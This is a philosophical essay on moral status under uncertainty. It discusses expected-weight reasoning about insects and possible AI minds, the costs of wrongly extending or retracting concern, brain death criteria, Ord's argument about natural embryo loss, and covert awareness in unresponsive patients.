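His threshold leaves open what to do about smaller chances. Some philosophers think that every risk counts, however small. On that view, a one in a quintillion chance of killing 10,000 people counts only as much as a hundred-trillionth of a death. The view becomes harder to accept when the number of beings is enormous. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that bacteria are sentient, that each would matter a billionth as much as a human, and that there are 10³⁰ of them. Their total expected weight would equal that of a trillion humans. Sebo calls this kind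 of problem "Pascal's bugging", after a puzzle about tiny probabilities of vast stakes.

Other philosophers ignore any probability below a certain threshold, which would exclude the bacteria. But Floris and Timmer's objection to thresholds for moral status could also be raised against this one. If the threshold were exactly one in a thousand, a slight fall in the probability could remove trillions of beings from consideration. Sebo can reply that he claims only that the threshold should be no higher than one in a thousand. He thinks he may often ignore the microbes in his own body, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find his reason for this unclear.

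### Ten thousand insects

Deserving some consideration is compatible with deserving very little. One way to estimate how much is to calculate an expected weight:

expected weight = probability of sentience × weight of each being if sentient × number of beings

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that insects are sentient, that a sentient insect would have 1 per cent of a human's weight, and that a decision affects 10,000 insects. Their expected weight is 0.10 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10, equal to 10 humans with comparable interests at stake.

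This figure is an average that could not itself turn out to be the true value. If the insects belong to one species, they are probably all sentient or all not. There is then a 90 per cent chance that they count for nothing morally and a 10 per cent chance that they count for as much as 100 humans. A rescuer who followed the calculation would let five people die to save the insects, knowing that saving them would probably do no good.

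Sebo describes a precautionary principle that could require even more of her. Under it, people who are unsure whether a being matters assume that it does. The insects would then count for as much as 100 humans, with no discount for uncertainty. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong distinguish this kind of caution from ordinary calculation. Paying 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, for example, is cautious in the strict sense because the expected loss is only 5. They find it unclear whether Birch favours such caution, and Sebo stays neutral.

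### Could insects or AI systems outweigh humanity?

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong apply the same reasoning to the whole planet. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁹ insects, and suppose that each has a 10 per cent chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience. The expected weight of all insects is then 10¹², compared with about 8 × 10⁹ for humanity, a ratio of roughly 125 to 1. Sebo cites a lower estimate of 10¹⁸ insects, which still gives a ratio of more than 12 to 1. An assembly that represented species in proportion to their expected weight would have very few human members, and might consider demolishing London a proportionate way to prevent all the animal deaths there.

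They also imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. If each ant has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and a millionth of a human's moral weight, the colony counts as much as the neighbour. If each ant instead has the 1 per cent weight used in the earlier example, the colony counts as much as 10,000 neighbours.

A defender of human priority could say that humans have far richer minds than ants. But future AI systems might have richer minds than humans, and their interests could then outweigh ours by the same reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think it suspiciously convenient to claim that humans are just above the last threshold that matters. They disagree about what follows, since one is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather revise any principle that implies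 this, much as Norcross's Texan kept his view of factory farming and gave up his view of the puppies.

Birch can answer that his principles do not require anyone to add up weights. They forbid gratuitous suffering, and they allow a distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Someone who saves her neighbour from the trolley has not been reckless towards the ants. The conclusion about London follows only if small interests add up without limit, which many reasonable moral views reject.

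This is a good reply, but it depends mostly on what counts as "proportionate". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a more radical version of Birch, who accepts the same principles but thinks human assemblies would be too biased to apply them. Birch could say that a decision needs public consent to be legitimate. That would explain why a government should follow the assembly's advice, but it would not show that the assembly had weighed the ants correctly.

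Sebo can less easily object to adding up weights. In a 2023 article that assumes classical utilitarianism, he accepts what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", that if ants would experience more pleasure in total than humans, people should, other things being equal, bring about the ant population. His reasons for not acting on this now are practical. Most insects die young, so their lives may contain more suffering than pleasure, and people know little about how to improve them. Humans also have special duties to those close to them, and must look after themselves to keep helping others. For now, he recommends policies that benefit humans and other beings together, such as ending factory farming.

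These reasons justify caution about large schemes to help insects. They are less convincing in the trolley case, where the rescuer knows exactly how to save the ants and the human could be a stranger. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also object that Sebo's advice is too mild. They argue that if insects and fish outweigh humans, asking people to prioritise themselves a little less is like asking a brutal slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often.

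A better reason to resist the radical conclusion is that nobody knows the weights. If an insect had a billionth of a human's sentience instead of a millionth, the ratio of 125 to 1 would become 1 to 8, and humanity would outweigh the insects. No existing measurement can rule out either figure. A decision to sacrifice people would depend entirely on which figure was right, whereas stunning a crab is such a small burden that it would be reasonable across a very wide range of estimates.

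### The costs of error

Birch opens his book with Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors wrongly assumed that she was unconscious and kept a tube in her throat for months without sedation. He argues that such mistakes usually do terrible harm, while the harm from treating a non-sentient being as sentient tends to be less serious and easier to control. Danaher's *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds* sets out the general form of this argument.

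1. Someone must choose between two actions without knowing whether a being has moral status.
2. If the being has moral status, one action would be seriously wrong and the other would be acceptable.
3. If it does not, both would be acceptable, and the risky action would bring little extra benefit.
4. People should minimise expected moral costs.
5. So she should choose the safer action.

The argument works well for a cook deciding whether to stun a crab. Let *H* be the loss from hurting a sentient crab, *C* the loss from stunning one that feels nothing, and *p* the probability that the crab is sentient. If correct decisions carry no loss, stunning has the lower expected loss when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If the pain is 99 times as bad as the wasted effort, she should stun the crab when *p* is above 1 per cent. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be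 50 per cent.

So the argument depends on comparing the harms on each side, and an appeal to caution cannot replace that comparison. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that caution about hurting fish supports banning some kinds of fishing, but caution about restricting people's liberty and livelihoods supports allowing them. Someone influenced by John Stuart Mill might say that the state should leave people free until it has good evidence that they are harming a sentient being.

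Danaher thinks that wrongly including robots and other AI systems may be a worse error than wrongly excluding them. If people gave high moral status to machines that felt nothing, they would spend time, attention and money on them that humans and animals needed. He accepts that wrongly excluding AI systems could be catastrophic, because people would deny rights to beings that deserved them and might cause them great suffering. The saved resources would hardly count as a moral benefit.

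Some people hope that caring about machines would make us more compassionate in general, just as parents find they can love a second child without loving the first any less. Danaher, who has two children, replies that although his love may have grown, he has no more time than before. He also cites a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues, who asked about 1,000 Americans to place various beings within a circle of moral concern. Participants' total concern was about the same whether they favoured humans or nature, and about a third of participants placed animals or parts of nature ahead of marginalised humans.

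This is limited support for his view. The participants were not a representative sample, as Danaher acknowledges, and the study was about animals and nature, not machines. Where people place a being in a circle may also not predict how much they would do for it, or whom they would stop helping.

Danaher's stronger point is that people can avoid wronging an AI system by not creating one whose moral status is in doubt. They do not have this option with crabs, which exist regardless. But Danaher admits that developers may be unable to resist building such systems, and in 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, was already claiming that the company's language model LaMDA might be sentient. Once such a system exists, its makers can no longer avoid the risk this way.

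Danaher's conclusion also depends on how much moral status people would be granting. He assumes a status close to a human's, including a right to life, and expects his argument to be much less persuasive for a very low degree of status. A developer could therefore accept his conclusion and still store a retired model instead of deleting it, because if the precaution proved unnecessary, the developer would have lost little more than the cost of storage.

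## When should concern be retracted?

It matters what entitles people to withdraw concern they have already given, because the consequences can be irreversible. A developer who stores a retired model can restore it if better evidence turns up, but a doctor who switches off a ventilator usually can't undo the decision. Sometimes people withdraw concern because they discover that a being never had the property they credited it with, or that it has since lost it. Sometimes they learn nothing new about the being, but find that treating it as a full moral patient commits them to a conclusion they cannot accept.

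### The doll and the actor

Suppose a woman sees what looks like a baby lying still in a locked car on a hot day. She smashes the window and finds a lifelike doll. Her concern for it ends at once, because she had taken its face as a sign of a mind and now knows it looks like a baby's only because the vinyl was moulded that way. She has no moral principle to revise, and she was right to break the glass given the evidence she had.

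An audience watching an actor scream on stage withdraws much less concern. He is still a moral patient, and they have only stopped believing that he is in pain. Even concluding that he is not in pain may go too far, because the script explains the scream whether or not he is hurt, so the scream is no longer evidence either way. If he breaks his ankle during a torture scene, his scream may sound just as it did the night before, and the audience will applaud. The woman at the car knows more, because she can see that the doll is made of nothing that could feel.

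Explaining away a resemblance removes one reason for concern, but others may remain. Once a doll's resemblance to a person is explained away, there are no others. A sceptic who explains a crab's flinch as a reflex still has to account for the way crabs tend their wounds. A developer who points out that a language model learned its complaints from human writing has given a reason to discount them, as we discount an actor's cries on stage, but has not yet shown that the model, like a doll, gives no other reason for concern.

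### Brain death

Before hospitals had ventilators, people had little reason to argue about when a patient had died, since the brain dies within minutes once breathing and heartbeat stop. A ventilator can keep the heart beating in someone whose brain will never work again. In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors declare such a patient dead.

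Its strict tests required that the patient not respond even to intense pain, make no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator, and have no reflexes, with wide pupils that did not react to bright light. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity helped confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and drugs such as barbiturates.

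The committee gave two reasons for wanting a new definition. The condition was a great burden on these patients, their families, hospitals and people waiting for beds, and the old definition could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Neither reason shows that the patient has lost what made her a moral patient. The committee came closest to showing this when it remarked that an organ that has permanently stopped working is for all practical purposes dead. But a kidney can also permanently stop working while the person stays alive. The committee needed to name the property that matters and add that the brain supports it.

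The committee treated the question as a medical one. In 1958, an Arkansas court had ruled on the case of a woman who lay in a coma for 17 days after a car crash that killed her husband. The court refused to consider evidence that she had died at the same moment as he did, reasoning that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead". The committee expected the law to accept new criteria for death once doctors agreed on them. But doctors and judges could have agreed on every fact about the woman's brain and still disagreed about whether she was dead, because a neurologist can find out whether a brain has permanently stopped working but not whether that loss amounts to death.

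Philosophers and theologians were attacking the committee within three years, as The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Death Committee Called Callous* reported. De Georgia's *History of brain death as death* observes that doctors worldwide now accept brain death, but many of the controversies remain open. One is which property the tests are meant to detect. If it is the capacity for consciousness, permanently vegetative patients who breathe without help have lost it too, yet hardly anyone would bury them while they are still breathing. If it is the functioning of the organism as a whole, some patients diagnosed as brain dead may still have it. The neurologist Alan Shewmon collected cases of such patients whose bodies survived on a ventilator for months or even years. Some healed wounds, and some pregnant women carried their pregnancies further.

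Much of this dispute is about the word "dead", and we can judge the patient's moral status without settling it. Someone who thinks moral status depends on sentience can say that the patient lost it when she lost all capacity for experience, even if her organism is still alive. Wetlesen, who gives moral weight to an organism's striving to maintain itself, could not withdraw concern from Shewmon's patients entirely.

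Doctors did not need a new definition of death to stop treatment, either. The committee itself cited a 1957 address in which Pope Pius XII said that doctors need not use extraordinary means indefinitely in hopeless cases. A family can accept this and still regard the patient as alive. It is harder to accept removing a beating heart from a patient regarded as alive. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog recalls the question of whether heart donors were already dead or were killed by the surgeons who took their hearts.

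The retraction therefore made the most difference where other people had the most to gain. To avoid any appearance of self-interest, the committee advised that doctors with no part in the transplant should declare the death. That rule didn't cover the people who wrote the definition, who included Joseph Murray, the surgeon who had performed the first successful kidney transplant. This is a good reason to want an argument for the definition that doesn't appeal to the need for hospital beds or organs, though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

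### Ord's "Scourge"

An early embryo has not lost any capacities it once had, and observing it more closely would not settle its moral status. In *The scourge*, Ord (2008) argues against giving embryos full moral status by considering what would follow if they had it.

1. From conception, an embryo has the same moral status as an adult.
2. More than 60 per cent of embryos die naturally before birth.
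3. So natural embryo loss is one of the greatest problems of our time, and people must do almost everything they can to prevent it.

Ord expects readers to find the conclusion incredible and to give up the first claim. He estimates that 56 per cent of embryos are lost by six weeks and 63 per cent by birth, or more than 200 million a year. About 7.6 million people a year were dying of cancer, so saving one in twenty of these embryos would save more lives than curing cancer. *Abortion puzzles, part two* (Cognition and Culture, 2008) quotes him as saying that a mother of three could expect to have lost about five embryos.

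These figures are uncertain, because a hormone test can detect an embryo only once it begins to implant, about a week after fertilisation. The main direct evidence about that first week comes from 34 embryos that two researchers collected from surgical patients over 15 years. In *Early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction*, Jarvis (2017) concludes that 40 to 60 per cent of embryos may die before birth, and that the data do not support estimates of 70 per cent or more.

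Blackshaw and Rodger, who defend full moral status from conception, point out in *The Problem of Spontaneous Abortion* (2019) that perhaps a third of miscarriages contain no identifiable embryo and may never have involved a human organism. If a share *r* of embryos die before birth and there are 133 million births a year, then 133 million × *r*/(1 − *r*) embryos die each year.

| Share lost before birth | Losses a year | Losses a year, leaving out a third |
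|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 89 million | 59 million |
| 50 per cent | 133 million | 89 million |
| 60 per cent | 200 million | 133 million |
| 63 per cent (Ord) | 226 million | 151 million |

About 56 million people die each year after birth. Even the lowest estimate in the table is slightly higher, so better data make the disaster smaller but don't eliminate it.

### Replies from defenders of full status

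Several defenders of full status note that some societies have lost half their infants, and that this did not make those infants matter less. They are right, but Ord's argument is about what people would have to do in response to a high death rate. He does not infer low status from the rate itself.

Blackshaw and Rodger stress that most of these deaths cannot be prevented. They attribute about 60 per cent to chromosomal abnormalities, which doctors cannot treat in the womb and which usually end a pregnancy before the woman knows about it. That excuses people from saving these embryos now, but if an untreatable disease killed tens of millions of adults a year, research into it would be urgent. *Should Evangelicals Support IVF* (2024), a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, suggests that future IVF might prevent many of the chromosomal deaths. If so, people who believe embryos have full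 moral status might have to prefer IVF to natural conception, though many of them now oppose IVF because it destroys embryos.

Another reply is that equal status does not make every death equally bad. Blackshaw and Rodger use McMahan's view that the badness of a death depends partly on how closely the victim's present mind connects with the future she loses. An embryo has no mind, so on this view its death is much less bad for it than an adult's death is for the adult. Replying to commentators, Ord says that his argument requires only that the two deaths be roughly comparable, and that anyone who thinks an embryo's death is far less bad should say so more clearly. The reply from McMahan's view applies equally to an embryo that dies in an abortion or a laboratory, so the objection to those deaths then has to rest on the wrongness of killing.

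Many defenders are willing to rest their view on a prohibition on killing. According to an essay in Public Discourse, respect for embryos rules out deliberately killing them for research. Someone can believe that killing strangers is wrong without believing that she must devote her life to preventing their deaths. The philosopher Amy Berg objects that campaigners against abortion are choosing which deaths to prevent, not whether to kill, and would only be letting the other deaths happen. Blackshaw and Rodger answer that citizens share responsibility for killings their laws permit. This gives campaigners a reason to put abortion first, but it does not make tens of millions of other deaths a minor matter.

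Blackshaw and Rodger accept much of the conclusion. They say that people who already regard 56 million abortions a year as one of humanity's worst problems will not find it absurd that miscarriage is a serious problem too. So some people accept what Ord thought nearly everyone would reject, and his argument can be no stronger than a reader's confidence that those people are mistaken.

Ord also doubts that defenders of full moral status believe in it, since they show little interest in miscarriage. Hershenov (2020) reads this as the charge that they misunderstand their own deepest commitments, and offers a different explanation of their conduct. Whatever the explanation, their conduct is poor evidence about moral status. Distant strangers still matter, even though people who say they matter as much as neighbours rarely give accordingly.

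### Giving up the principle or the judgement

Warren handles such conflicts using reflective equilibrium, a method Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice*. A person starts from her considered judgements, which are those she makes calmly, knowing the relevant facts and with nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that explain these judgements, and where a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either. Rawls thought any judgement could be revised, but he treated some, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as provisional fixed points.

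Suppose a reader of Ord is 70 per cent sure that embryos have full moral status, 80 per cent sure that this would make natural embryo loss one of the greatest disasters, and 95 per cent sure that embryo loss is not one of the greatest disasters. The three claims cannot all be true, so her doubts about them should add up to at least 100 per cent. They add up to 55 (30 + 20 + 5), so she has to add at least 45 points of doubt. Ord hopes she will add them to her doubt about full status. She could instead use the distinction between killing and letting die to doubt the link between full status and disaster, or she could decide that embryo loss is a disaster after all. Readers of the calculation in which insects outweigh humanity face the same kind of choice.

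Reflective equilibrium requires a person to make her moral views consistent, but it doesn't specify how. The natural policy of giving up whichever view she was least sure of can lead her to keep a terrible one, since people have been very sure of terrible things.

### What entitles a judgement to stand fast?

Rawls's conditions rule out a slave owner's confidence in slavery, because he stood to gain from it, but many people who owned no slaves agreed with him. Beyond meeting those conditions, a confident judgement deserves more trust if people still hold it after listening to those it excludes. It also deserves more trust if nothing unrelated to its truth, such as habit or unease at unfamiliar faces, would explain their confidence just as well.

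The conviction that nobody may lower the status of disabled people for the sake of consistency does well on these tests, since knowing disabled people better tends to strengthen it. The judgement that embryo loss is no great disaster does less well. Embryos cannot object, and people who want abortion or IVF to be available have a reason to accept the judgement. People might also be calm about embryo deaths simply because they mostly don't see them. According to *Human embryo implantation*, more than half of the losses after implantation happen too early to be detected.

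The judgement can also be reasonably explained by the fact that an early embryo has no mind, so nothing can go badly from its point of view. I find this more persuasive than the strength of the feeling alone, but it is an argument from sentience that defenders of full moral status have already heard. Ord's figures are most useful to people who accepted full status without considering what it would commit them to.

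The exclusions people now remember with shame are a selective record, so they don't show that it is safer to distrust every confident exclusion. People count an exclusion as a mistake once they have changed their minds about it. Few are ashamed of exclusions they still accept, such as no longer making offerings to statues.

### Patients who could hear

*Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Adrian Owen and colleagues, 2006) describes a 23-year-old woman who had shown no sign of awareness in the five months since a road accident. She passed a test that asked her to imagine playing tennis and walking through her home. Her brain activity lasted until the researchers told her to rest, so it was unlikely to be an automatic reaction to the words. According to *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, the first large study of such patients suggested that about 10 per cent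 could do the same.

In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues studied 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres, using brain scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, or both. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 per cent) showed a response in their brain activity.

*Can she hear me?* applies the one-in-four figure to patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, also called the vegetative state. But the 241 also included people who showed some signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. Among patients in a coma or vegetative state, about 28 of 140 responded, or one in five, based on the percentages that Bodien and colleagues report. The sample was also not representative, and the rate ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across centres.

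Passing one of these tests is a strong reason to restore concern, but the tests also miss many people. Of the 112 patients who did visibly follow commands or speak, only 43 passed. If aware but unresponsive patients fail as often as these did, and unaware patients always fail, then a doctor who initially gave a patient a 50 per cent chance of being aware should still give her a nearly 40 per cent chance after a failed test. A failed test is therefore only a weak reason to withdraw concern.

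This is a reason not to treat a patient's lack of visible response as proof that the patient is unconscious. It does not count against the Harvard tests, which also require the loss of breathing and reflexes.

### Should retraction need stronger evidence than extension?

The best argument for requiring more evidence to retract concern than to extend it is that mistaken retractions tend to be hard to discover. Kate Bainbridge's doctors could learn that they had been wrong about her because she recovered enough to tell them. If they had let her die, her silence would have seemed to confirm their view. When people wrongly extend concern to a being, they can still study it and correct the mistake later.

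The best argument on the other side appeals to formal equality. Two species of shrimp might have exactly the same evidence of sentience while the law protects only one. If the law extends protection at a 30 per cent chance of sentience and removes it only below 10 per cent, then at 20 per cent it will keep protecting one species and ignoring the other. The only difference between them is which one people considered first, and that is morally irrelevant. Keeping beings on the list can also place a heavy burden on others, as the Harvard committee rightly recognised when it pointed out that other patients needed the hospital beds.

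I think the second argument is right about retraction in general. Early retraction is so dangerous for a patient because death is irreversible, but boiling a crab is just as irreversible, even if the cook never extended concern to crabs. Self-interest also biases decisions about both extending and retracting concern, since it can affect a fishing company as easily as a transplant surgeon. The rule for weighing errors about stunning crabs therefore applies here unchanged, whether or not anyone protected the being before.

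Unresponsive patients still have a stronger claim to concern than this rule alone would give them. A patient was once a paradigm case, so doctors start with far better evidence that she could feel than anyone has about a shrimp, and it should take stronger evidence to conclude that she no longer can. People, unlike shrimps, also plan their lives expecting that others won't stop caring about them when they can no longer speak up, and a hospital that withdrew concern too readily would frighten patients who are still well enough to worry.

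Doctors can also withdraw some kinds of care while keeping others. They can stop a treatment that has no prospect of helping but still give the patient pain relief and tell her what they are about to do. Little is lost by telling her if she cannot hear them.
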